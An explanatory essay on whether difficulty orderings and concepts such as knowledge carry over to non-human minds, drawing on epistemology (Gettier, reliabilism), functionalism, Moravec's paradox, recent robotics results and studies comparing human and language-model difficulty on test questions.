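# Whether Difficulty and Concepts Such as Knowledge Carry Over to Minds Built Differently

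## The four claims and the philosophy they need

People who think about the minds of animals, aliens or machines mostly start from the human mind, the only kind they have experienced, and they tend to make two assumptions. The first is that the same tasks are easy or hard for every mind, so what a child does without effort should be easy for any clever machine, and what takes a mathematician years should be hard for it. The second is that words such as "know" and "believe" apply to any mind that is capable enough.

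Both assumptions appear, mixed together, in a short 2015 exchange on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In May, Mark Friedenbach, who ran a reading group on the site's central essays, announced his departure in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*. Among other complaints, he rejected the analogy that humans will be as helpless before a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at nearly everything, as a chimpanzee is when trying to predict what a human will do. He called this nonsense. People have no intuition for the eleven dimensions of string theory, he wrote, but they still reason about them using mathematical models. He thought they could reason about a superintelligence the same way.

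In the comments, a reader agreed and went further, arguing that any correct belief puts people on an equal footing with the machine because a godlike intelligence could find no more truth in it. Another commenter called this anthropomorphism, since thoughts that come easily to us might be very hard for an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) if its makers had built it differently. The reader didn't see the anthropomorphism and replied that the concept of knowledge "would be pretty universal". The other commenter's restatement amounted to a new objection, that with different mental machinery, people might arrive at beliefs that the AI never considers, and vice versa.

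They were talking past each other, because at least four claims were on the table:

- *Difficulty carries over.* The ranking of tasks from easy to hard (the difficulty ordering) is the same for the other mind as for ours.
- *Application.* Our concept is true of the other mind. It knows things, whether or not it has any idea of knowing.
- *Possession.* The other mind has the concept itself and uses it, for instance by keeping track of what others know.
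- *Convergence.* The other mind, working on its own, arrives at the same categories or beliefs as we do.

The objection began as a denial that difficulty carries over and ended as a denial of convergence. "Pretty universal" could mean that the concepts apply to all minds or that all minds have them, and the reader never had to choose between these meanings. The remark that a correct belief is simply correct is not one of the four claims. It concerns truth, and someone could accept it while rejecting all four.

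Ordinary cases show that some of these claims can be true while others are false. A pocket calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers about as easily as two one-digit numbers, while a person needs several minutes for the longer ones. Both can get the same answers even though they differ in which problems are harder for them. (This is not quite convergence, since engineers built the arithmetic into the calculator.) A rat may know where the food is without having the concept of knowledge, so the concept can apply to an animal that doesn't have it. If two gamblers each feel certain, for no reason, that a coin will land tails, and it does, they have independently arrived at the same true belief, but neither of them knew it would. Two historians may both have the concept of knowledge, find the same archives difficult, and still reach opposite beliefs about why a war began.

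Possession without application is harder to find. The closest case is the victim of a Cartesian demon, an imaginary deceiver who feeds a person false experiences. The victim has the concept of knowledge but is wrong nearly every time they use it. Outside such thought experiments, a creature that can use the concept well enough to track what others know thereby knows something about them. So in practice possession probably does bring application with it, and the independence is not perfectly symmetrical.

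In another comment under *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, the writer denied that difficulty carries over and argued that intelligence is not a single scale. The writer said that evolution has tuned people heavily for social life, while an AI might speed up medical research yet remain "utterly befuddled by social conventions" because nobody had programmed it to understand them. This prediction now looks wrong for systems that learn from human writing, which is full of social convention. But the reasoning behind it still holds, because what a mind finds easy depends on what evolution, training or a programmer has already put there.

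*The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, an older essay from the same site, uses a counting argument to advise against generalising over all possible minds. Even among minds whose complete specification fits into a trillion bits, there are about 2 to the power of a trillion possible specifications. A claim of the form "all minds do X" therefore has that many chances to be false, while "at least one mind does X" has that many chances to be true.

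This is a good warning against carelessness, but the number of cases a claim covers doesn't settle whether it is true. "Every multiple of four is even" covers infinitely many cases and holds in all of them. Some claims about minds may hold for every mind for the same reason, because they follow from what the words mean. For example, no mind, however it is built, knows that Paris is in Spain, because knowing something requires it to be true. We need to look at what philosophers think knowledge is to see how much of the concept applies to every mind in this way.

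### What it takes to know something

The kind of knowledge at issue is propositional knowledge: knowing *that* something is so, for example that Alyssa is a musician. Knowing Alyssa is something else, and so, on most views, is knowing how to ride a bicycle. The traditional account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out in detail, gives three conditions. A subject S knows a proposition p exactly when all of them hold:

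1. the proposition is true;
2. S believes it;
3. S has a justification for that belief.

Philosophers call this the justified-true-belief account, or JTB. Its critics were the first to state it in this form, in the twentieth century, though it has a reputation as the orthodox view since ancient times.

The truth condition makes knowledge *factive*, meaning that one can know only what is true, although one can believe what is false. In 2016 many people believed that Hillary Clinton would win the American presidential election, and some would have said they knew it, but nobody knew it, because she lost. The philosopher Allan Hazlett takes such talk literally and denies that "know" is factive, while most epistemologists treat such talk as exaggeration. Truth does not depend on proof. If a coin lands heads and nobody ever looks, it is still true that it landed heads.

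Factivity is therefore the part of the concept of knowledge that carries over easily to every mind. If a machine or an octopus knows something, that thing is true, but factivity doesn't settle whether either of them knows anything.

The belief condition has caused less trouble, except for one case that matters for any system that answers questions. In 1966, Colin Radford described a man, Albert, who takes a quiz on English history convinced that he knows none of it. Asked when Queen Elizabeth died, he says 1603, thinking he is guessing. He gets this and most of the other questions right because he once learned the material and never forgot it. Radford held that Albert knows Elizabeth died in 1603 but does not believe it. It could be replied that Albert has a tacit belief, or that he lacks knowledge after all. But many ordinary speakers side with Radford, and the case casts doubt on the idea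 that anyone who reliably gives a right answer must believe it.

The justification condition is meant to exclude luck. Both gamblers with the coin had a true belief but no grounds for it. Philosophers disagree about what counts as grounds. Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is inside the subject, such as evidence available to introspection. Externalists also count facts outside the subject, such as how often beliefs formed in the same way turn out true.

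Edmund Gettier showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) that a justified belief can still be true by luck. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore believes, with strong evidence, that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He infers from this that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket.

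Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket, though he has never counted them. He believes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and this is true. His belief is also justified, because he inferred it correctly from something he had good reason to accept. It meets all three conditions, yet Gettier found it clear that Smith does not know it. The belief is true because of the coins in Smith's own pocket, but Smith based it on a count of the coins in the pocket of the man he wrongly expected to get the job.

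Cases like this are now called Gettier cases, although the idea is much older. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described travellers who mistake a mirage for water, hurry towards it, and find real water under a rock at that spot. Researchers have since used surveys to test whether people everywhere refuse to call this knowledge.

The obvious repair is to forbid inference from a falsehood, since Smith reasoned from a false belief about Jones. This doesn't help with cases that involve no inference. Suppose James sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes there is a dog there. He is looking at a perfect robot dog, and his belief is true only because a real dog is lying out of sight a few feet away. Robert Nozick instead requires the belief to be *sensitive*, meaning that S would not believe p if p were false. Ernest Sosa requires it to be *safe*, meaning that p is true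 in all nearby possible situations in which S believes it. Each proposal has counterexamples or is vague. Safety, for example, depends on how similar a situation must be to count as nearby.

Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that this was bound to happen, and gave a recipe for producing new Gettier cases. If someone adds a condition X to justified true belief, and X does not guarantee truth, there will be a case where a belief is justified and meets X but is false. Changing the story so that the belief is true by luck produces a new Gettier case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, there is still no consensus that any solution has succeeded. Hetherington (2016), in *Gettier problem*, questions whether knowledge has an analysis at all.

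For minds unlike ours, two responses to this history matter most. The first replaces justification with reliability. On the simplest reliabilist account, S knows that p if p is true, S believes it, and a reliable cognitive process produced the belief, meaning one that yields a high proportion of true beliefs. Fred Dretske wanted an account on which a frog, a rat or his dog could know things. He asked what an animal that inherited a perfectly reliable mechanism for forming beliefs, and a disposition to act on them, would gain by also having a justification for thinking the mechanism reliable. It would probably gain nothing, and the ordinary use of "know" supports Dretske, since people readily say that a dog knows where its lead is.

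A defender of justified true belief can still allow that a rat might have knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge* point out that a belief can be justified without anyone having gone through the activity of justifying it. Even so, it is odd to ask whether a frog's beliefs are justified under a strict internalist reading, while under reliabilism the question is straightforward. So the application claim can be true on one theory of knowledge and false on another, even if all the facts about the animal are the same.

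Reliabilism has its own problem, which Alvin Goldman illustrated in 1976. Henry is driving through a county where, unknown to him, nearly all the barns are façades. He happens to look at the one real barn and thinks "there's a barn". His eyesight is reliable and his belief is true, but most philosophers have been reluctant to say he knows. If they are right, whether a process gives knowledge depends on the surroundings as well as on the process, since Henry's eyesight would give him knowledge in a county with ordinary barns. The same problem arises when we ask whether a machine knows something, because a machine that is reliable on one range of questions can be unreliable just outside it.

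The second response, the knowledge-first view, takes knowledge as basic instead of explaining it as belief plus other ingredients. Its best-known defender, Timothy Williamson, accepts that knowledge requires safety. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks one may have to decide whether someone knows before one can decide whether the belief was safe, so safety cannot be one of the ingredients. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he treats knowing as a state of mind in its own right, and as the most general of the factive states (those that require their content to be true), so anyone who sees that it is raining, or remembers that it rained, also knows it.

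His argument for counting knowledge as a state of mind is partly about explaining behaviour. A burglar ransacks a house all night looking for a diamond, despite the growing risk, because he knows there is one in the house. If he had only a true belief that it was there, based on a false report that it was under the bed, he would have looked under the bed, found nothing and perhaps left. Critics answer that the burglar's other beliefs, and how firmly he held them, fully explain his behaviour, and that a state of mind should not depend on where a diamond is. The dispute is unresolved, but it bears on concept possession because if belief is not part of knowledge, a creature could have some concept of knowing without any concept of believing. On the traditional account, that looks impossible, or at least very strange.

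### The same function in a different build

None of these accounts mentions neurons. Most philosophers of mind who think machines could have beliefs rely on *functionalism*, the view that a state is a belief or a pain because of its role, meaning what typically causes it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what behaviour results. For example, looking into the fridge tends to cause the belief that there is milk in it. Together with a wish for milk, that belief leads a person to go to the kitchen, unless they also believe the milk is a month old. Functionalists hold that any state that plays this role is the belief that there is milk in the fridge.

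Hilary Putnam put the view forward in the 1960s, comparing minds with computing machines. He concluded that different materials can have the same mental state, much as a clock can run on a spring or a quartz crystal. This is known as *multiple realisability*. Putnam used it to argue against the theory that pain simply is a certain kind of brain activity, since an octopus can plausibly be in pain even though its nervous system is very different from ours.

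Functionalism leaves room for applying concepts such as knowledge to machines. But a mind that does the same things as ours could still be very different inside, because two systems can match perfectly at one level of detail and differ completely at the next. Functionalists still have to say how detailed their description of what a mind does should be.

Sorting a list into order gives a clean example, with nothing mental about it. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and compares each with those already in place, working backwards from the largest, until it finds the right spot. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method and interleaves the results. Give either one a list of 1,000 different numbers and the output is identical, always. The work is another matter:

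| Order of the 1,000 numbers at the start | Comparisons, insertion sort | Comparisons, merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Already sorted | 999 | about 5,000 |
| Shuffled | about 250,000 | about 8,700 |
| Reversed | 499,500 | about 5,000 |

Insertion sort does twice as much work on a reversed list, its worst case, as on a shuffled one, whereas merge sort does more work on the shuffled list. The two programs compute the same function but differ in which inputs are harder. An observer who saw only the outputs could not tell which program was running, and someone who knew insertion sort well would guess wrong about which list is harder for merge sort.

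Including every internal step in the description of the role would remove the gap but create another problem, which Ned Block pointed out in the 1970s. If functionalists describe the role in fine detail, taken from human psychology, they deny minds to creatures that merely do things another way. Block called this chauvinism. If they describe it loosely, they grant minds to systems that plainly have none, which he called liberalism. Nobody has found a level of detail that everyone accepts, so functionalism by itself does not settle how alike two architectures must be. An architecture here is the set of parts in an information-processing system, what each part does, and how they connect.

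The artificial systems that people now argue about most are large language models, or LLMs. An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program shows the network enormous amounts of text, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. Developers then usually train it further, on people's judgements of its answers and on tasks whose results a computer can check, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and operates software. Nobody enters facts into the network one by one. Researchers who look inside it find the weights and, for any given text, long lists of numbers that the weights produce on the way to a prediction. None of this is labelled as a belief, so researchers need experiments to find out whether anything in those numbers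 functions as one.

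## Chess and walking: Moravec's paradox

The best-known comparison of what is hard for people and for computers, now called Moravec's paradox, comes from Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. If he was right, the human ordering of tasks by difficulty does not carry over to computers, since skills that toddlers have can be harder for a computer than adult-level checkers.

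Moravec, in *The Universal Robot*, described how researchers discovered this. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in geometry, solve calculus problems and play a good game of checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs performed about as well and as fast as first-year college students, while the best robot-control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. Years later, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but someone had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

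He also roughly estimated that an average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem-proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. The psychologist Steven Pinker's summary in *The Language Instinct* (1994) has no middle category. He wrote that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Researchers still repeat Pinker's version. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) presents it as fact, citing locomotion as easy for people but hard for computers and chess as the reverse.

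### Why old skills feel easy

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary:

1. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on how well they saw and moved.
2. Natural selection therefore organised large parts of the brain very efficiently for seeing and moving.
3. This machinery works mostly outside awareness, and nearly every person and animal has it, so its work feels effortless and impresses nobody.
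4. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Selection has had little time to improve it, and we are not very good at it.
5. An engineer who sets out to match human vision is therefore competing with an excellent design, while one who sets out to match human chess is competing with a poor one.

To show how much work the effortless skills conceal, Moravec (1998) estimated what it would take to replace a retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and motion before anything reaches the brain. It makes about a million such detections per image and processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching one retina would therefore take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions, or a billion a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total for a whole brain to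 100 trillion a second. (The last step is crude, since it treats the whole brain as being as well organised as the retina, and Moravec himself thought the reasoning parts were not.)

Age can't be the whole explanation. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He thinks a skill needs both a long history and a high value for survival and reproduction before selection optimises it heavily. An animal that communicates well gains little if the rest of its species communicates badly.

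Erdil also points out that evolution can't have stored the skill of seeing or walking in the human genome in finished form, because the genome is too small. It holds about 400 megabytes, while the strengths of the brain's connections amount to something like 100 terabytes of information, by his estimate. The genome can specify the brain's general layout, some instincts and a way of learning, and each child has to learn the rest.

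He then explains that the paradox surprises people because we tend to judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers outdo everyone else. One mathematician may easily be ten times as productive as another, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as their neighbour's. Heavy selection leaves little variation between people, so the skills that have been under selection longest look easy.

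This makes the explanation partly testable, because researchers can measure variation between people without studying machines. If Erdil is right, automation should come sooner for tasks where the best people far outperform the median person after equal training. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies the same idea to the American labour market. It uses variation in human performance as a stand-in for evolutionary optimisation, alongside three other measures: how much data exists for a task, how much of the skill is tacit (hard to put into words), and the gap in algorithmic efficiency.

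### Unrelated or inverted

People use the name "Moravec's paradox" for two incompatible claims. One is that human and machine difficulty are *unrelated*, so you can't predict how hard a task will be for a computer from how hard it is for people. The other is that they are *inverted*, so the tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers. Someone who believes in inversion should expect machines to take over scientific research before folding laundry, while someone who thinks the two are unrelated has no grounds for expecting either first.

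In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan attacked the inverted version in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. His first complaint is that nobody has ever tested it. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. But which tasks should go into the sample? Researchers who say that the paradox holds are thinking of the tasks their field finds interesting, and those come mostly from two of the four possible groups:

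| | Easy for computers | Hard for computers |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Telling how bright an image is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing football; making a bed |
| **Hard for people** | Multiplying ten-digit numbers; searching the web | Predicting hit songs; reading an undeciphered script |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks like those in the top left cell every day, and nobody remarks on it. The bottom right cell attracts little serious work because progress there is so poor. It includes large instances of NP-complete problems, for which there are strong mathematical reasons to think that no program will ever find exact solutions quickly in every case. The other two cells attract more attention. Football is a good test for a robot because we know the skill is possible, and web search is worth billions because people are so bad at it. Some tests, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles, are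 deliberately designed to be easy for people and hard for machines.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, 250 in each cell, so that human and machine difficulty are uncorrelated. If researchers discuss every task in the two mismatched cells but only one in ten of the others, they will discuss 500 mismatched tasks and 50 matched ones. The correlation among those 550 tasks is about −0.82. The inversion would look like a general rule, but it would come entirely from the choice of examples.

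Ordinary memory would produce the same illusion even if research funding had no effect. Psychologists use the term "availability heuristic" for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A computer that beats a grandmaster but can't pick up a pawn is memorable, while it is easy to forget that single-digit addition is easy for both computers and people, because everyone expected it.

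The selection argument is older than Moravec's book. In a history of AI's disputes, Allen Newell (1983), one of the field's founders, called it a "myth" that higher reasoning is relatively easy to automate and recognition very difficult. He traced this belief to a split around 1960 between two research camps, each of which picked the tasks that its own kind of system could approach most easily. Researchers who wrote programs that manipulated symbols chose games, theorems and puzzles, while those who worked with continuous quantities and networks chose the recognition of letters, speech and images.

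I think the selection argument defeats inversion as a general law, but it doesn't support the assumption that difficulty carries over, because Moravec compared particular abilities and didn't need a sample of all tasks. The argument also doesn't show that human and machine difficulty are unrelated. There may be no fact about their overall correlation, because there is no natural list of all tasks. Anyone can split one task into fifty or combine fifty into one.

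Erdil rejects "unrelated" for another reason. He thinks brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, so tasks that are hard for one should tend to be hard for the other, and that natural selection's peculiar priorities obscure this pattern. Such a pattern is often plausible within one family of tasks. Finding the shortest route through fifty cities is harder than through five for both a person and a program, even if the program is far better at both. Researchers have compared difficulty for people and programs question by question on tests, which avoids the problem of sampling every task there is.

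Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired, such as the 1970s planner STRIPS, worked only in small closed worlds with fully specified rules. Reasoning outside such worlds needs common sense, which believers in the paradox count among the things that are hard for computers. He suspects there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could acquire without everything animal brains learned first. The limits on machine reasoning might instead come from a lack of feedback, since nobody can grade a million legal arguments as quickly and accurately as a computer can score chess games.

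Moravec saw part of this problem. He complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, and he grouped common-sense knowledge with perception, where computers were a million times worse. With that grouping, "reasoning is easy for computers" applies only to formal reasoning in closed domains, which is a much less surprising claim.

Language models are some evidence against Narayanan's suspicion, though. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) notes that by the end of 2025 language models could solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't write down the answer with a pencil. Perhaps they absorbed the groundwork from human writing. If so, a system can get it without an animal's history. Narayanan also claimed that reasoning in open-ended fields such as law and science remained unsolved.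 That claim describes the start of 2026, and it is the part of his essay that later progress is most likely to make outdated.

### Vision after 2012 and robots in 2026

His last objection is that the paradox makes poor predictions, and his main example is computer vision. People once cited it as a standard case of something easy for humans and hard for machines. Around 2012 and 2013, object recognition improved sharply when researchers trained neural networks on graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared. The evolutionary age of sight had not changed, so it could not explain the improvement.

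This refutes the view that perception would always be hard for computers. It is less damaging to Moravec, who blamed much of the gap on slow computers and expected faster ones to close it. His forecasts are a better test of that explanation. In *The Universal Robot* he wrote that machines doing a billion computations a second could control a first generation of general-purpose robots, which he dated to about 2000–2010. He expected these robots to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. Erdil estimates that one H100, a recent graphics processor, has about the raw processing power of a whole brain. If computing power were the main obstacle, robots should be able to cook competently by now.

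In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded robots task by task in February 2026 and found that none had attempted a complete recipe such as pasta or a salad. The closest thing to a furniture-assembling robot positioned one type of plank while a person did all the screwing. A humanoid from the company Figure sorted packages for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95 per cent, but was about four times slower than a human worker. Robots did much better where a company could arrange the surroundings to suit them. Warehouse picking robots were over 99 per cent reliable, according to roboticists interviewed for the paper, and delivery robots were already operating on the streets of several cities.

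In December 2025, Physical Intelligence, which builds AI models for robots, reported results from its own tests on household tasks such as turning a sock inside out, using a key and making a peanut butter sandwich. Its robots succeeded 52 per cent of the time on average, using a model fine-tuned on less than nine hours of data for most tasks. A comparison model that had learned from images and text, but had no large-scale training on robot data, failed at every task.

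Running has gone very differently. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in the summer of 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, beating Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. The fastest robot a year earlier took more than 20 seconds. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), which reports the race, explains the contrast by quoting Brian Machado, who runs a robotics company, as saying that when a robot dances, "the floor doesn't do anything". A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all respond differently when picked up.

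Running is easy to simulate because the floor is passive, so a robot can practise a movement many times in software. The resulting skill can be brittle. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes what Nvidia's Jim Fan calls the "blind gymnast" problem, in which a robot performs its routine superbly until it meets an unexpected kerb. Still, Moravec had classed both mobility and perception as hard for machines, and by 2026 parts of both had become easier for robots, while skill with hands lagged behind.

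That order is hard to explain by evolutionary age alone. Animals were walking on land long before any primate had a grasping hand, so legs should have been harder to copy than fingers. A defender could reply that walking upright on two legs is recent. The supply of training data fits the order better. Simulators provide plenty of data for running but little realistic data for handling soft or slippery objects. The web doesn't help much either because, as Physical Intelligence points out, nobody posts detailed instructions for moving your arm while you scrub a pan. Evolution may still matter indirectly, since people don't write down what they do without thinking.

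Differences in the amount of training data also complicate the best evidence for Erdil's view. In 2024 he predicted that AI would automate mathematics and software engineering before plumbing, car repair and surgery, and the results since then mostly fit. But there is far more text about mathematics and programming than there are recordings of plumbers' hands at work, so we can't tell from these results whether evolution or data explains them.

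Any rule about what is hard for "computers" also has to account for differences between them. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, tests the "mind" side of tasks separately from physical action. GPT-6, a language model from OpenAI, outscored six robot-control models on eight of the ten "mind" tasks. On one of those eight, it scored 94.0 and the best robot-control model scored 19.6. On another task, GPT-6 scored 0.3 and the robot model π0.5 scored 17.2. A task that is nearly impossible for one machine can be only difficult for another, much as a reversed list is the worst case for insertion sort but is easy for merge sort.

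### What effort measures

The paradox still shows that how hard a task feels to us is poor evidence of how much computation it takes. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec suggested that clerical calculation is tiring mostly because the mind has to suppress so much else to do it, such as the noise down the hall, family worries and the feel of the chair. The calculation itself takes very little computation. A few cogwheels in Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator could add better and faster than a person.

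Some tasks that feel effortless to people are hard for machines. A human hand can bend in roughly two dozen ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors, according to Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, but a person picking up a can of drink doesn't notice coordinating them. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, wrote in 1986 that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

Knowing about this hidden work doesn't make someone a good judge of what will be hard for a machine. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Benjie Holson, the roboticist who devised the household challenges, thought home robots were 15 years away. He picked tasks he expected current methods to fail at. He thought that spreading peanut butter would need a sense of force and that turning a sock inside out would need a hand with many fingers. Physical Intelligence's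 robots did both within months, using cameras and simple pincers. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, in a passage that Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints. In January 2026 he published a harder list, which includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no one who had announced a solution to any of them.

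## Test questions answered by both people and language models

A written test gives people and language models the same fixed list of questions, so researchers don't have to decide which of the world's tasks to count. The choice of questions still matters. A test designed to be hard for machines, such as ARC-AGI, can't show how the order of difficulty for people compares in general with the order for models. But examiners wrote most school and professional exams with only people in mind, so researchers can use them to check whether the questions that people get wrong are also the ones that models get wrong.

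They usually measure a question's difficulty by the share of test-takers who fail it. Doing this once for people and once for models gives two difficulty orderings, and Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely they match. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if a question's place in one gives no clue to its place in the other. Here is the calculation for five invented questions, ranked from easiest (1) to hardest (5):

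| Question | People who fail | Models that fail | Rank for people | Rank for models | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 25% | 30% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 40% | 20% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 60% | 70% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 85% | 50% | 5 | 4 | 1 |

If there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the total of the last column and n is the number of questions. Here S is 4 and n is 5, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

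The correlation depends only on how the questions rank by failure rate. If all the models' failure rates in the table fell to a tenth of their current values, it would still be 0.8. Models can therefore be far better than people and still fail more often on the questions that people find harder. But if the models answered every question correctly, there would be no ranking to compare.

### Word puzzles and confusing sentences

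In *The Shared Word* (2026), van Noord and Voors compared people and models on Dutch word puzzles. Each puzzle gives three clues to different meanings of one word. For *advocaat*, the clues describe a football coach (Dick Advocaat), an alcoholic drink similar to eggnog, and a lawyer. The solver has to come up with the word, with no list of options. Nine native speakers shared the work so that each of the 200 test puzzles had three human answers, about 54 per cent of them correct. The researchers then grouped the puzzles by how many of the three answers were correct and worked out each model's accuracy in each group. Four of the models show the range:

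| Model | No person correct (43 puzzles) | One correct (47) | Two correct (53) | All three correct (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fietje 2 Instruct (small, adapted to Dutch) | 4.3% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (maximum reasoning) | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

Accuracy mostly rises as the puzzles get easier for people, although the pattern is less regular for the weakest models. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, still scored 72.5 per cent on the 43 puzzles that all three people had failed. The researchers looked through these puzzles and couldn't find a single reason for its success.

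The model did much better than the people, but its mistakes suggest that puzzles people find hard also tend to be harder for it. The percentages in the table imply that it missed between 22 and 23 of the 200 puzzles on average, and just over half of those misses were among the 43 that no person solved.

Three answers per puzzle, however, is a crude measure of human difficulty. If one Dutch speaker in four can solve a puzzle, all three people will still fail it about 42 per cent of the time, so it can end up in the same group as a puzzle that almost nobody can solve. Some of the human failures came from giving up. The better of the two people who attempted the whole test had 79 answers initially marked wrong, and 47 of those were blanks.

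In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) tested seven sentence structures that psychologists already knew to be confusing. Four were "garden paths", which lead the reader into a wrong interpretation. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", for example, many readers think the man hunted the deer, and have to start again when they reach "ran". The other three structures involved nested clauses, several negatives, or two nouns that are easy to mix up.

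Each person saw one sentence, a word at a time, and had five seconds to answer a question about it, with late answers counted as wrong. People got 28.3 per cent right on average, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. The researchers gave the same questions to 31 models and ranked the seven sentence structures by average accuracy. In most model families, the larger models' rankings were closer to the human one. The closest match was OpenAI's o4-mini, with a correlation of 0.93.

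That figure comes from ranking only seven averages, so it is less impressive than it sounds. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, as in the invented example, and swapping two pairs of neighbouring structures in otherwise identical rankings would produce the same total. The figure can't show whether o4-mini misread the individual sentences that people misread. *HUME* (2025) has a similar limitation. It found a correlation of 0.52 between people's and models' performance on 19 pairings of a text task with a language, and individual models ranged from 0.30 to 0.57.

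GPT-5 matched the human ranking less closely than o4-mini did. The published averages for its low reasoning setting give a correlation of about 0.69. The biggest mismatch is on sentences like "The chef hired last month worked overtime", the easiest of the seven structures for people. GPT-5 got 65 per cent of these right, but 98 per cent of sentences with nested clauses. Overall, it scored 46.8 per cent on garden paths and 93.7 per cent on everything else, while people scored 25.8 and 32.4 per cent.

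Amouyal and colleagues suspect that memory explains the difference, though they haven't tested this. Nested clauses require a reader to hold several unfinished phrases in mind, which is hard when the words disappear one by one. A language model has the whole sentence available throughout. A garden-path sentence requires the reader to drop an interpretation, and a larger memory may not help with that. More reasoning raised GPT-5's average over all seven structures from 65.6 to 88.9 per cent, so even for a single model, the difficulty of a sentence depends on how much the model reasons before answering.

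Each sentence also had a plainer version, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". People did better on the plain versions. Models generally showed the same gap only if they were moderately capable, since weak models failed on both versions and strong ones got both right. The gap can therefore appear and then disappear as a family of models improves, so whether a model shows it is poor evidence about whether the model processes sentences as people do.

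### Exams and what models make of them

Exams have many more questions than these experiments, and often much better data on people. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used four sets of questions: 667 from the American medical licensing exam, 793 English reading questions from Cambridge, and 1,338 verbal and 1,385 mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. More than 300 medical students had answered each medical question.

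The researchers treated 21 language models as if they were a class of students. To estimate how hard each question was for this class, they used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the student's ability θ and the question's difficulty β:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. Fitting this formula to all the results at once gives an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. The researchers could then compare how difficult each question was for the models and for students.

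The correlations were low: 0.13 for medicine, 0.39 for SAT mathematics and about 0.3 for the other two. One reason is that the models got too many questions right. For about three-quarters of the medical questions, at least 90 per cent of the models gave the correct answer, so there was little difference in difficulty to rank.

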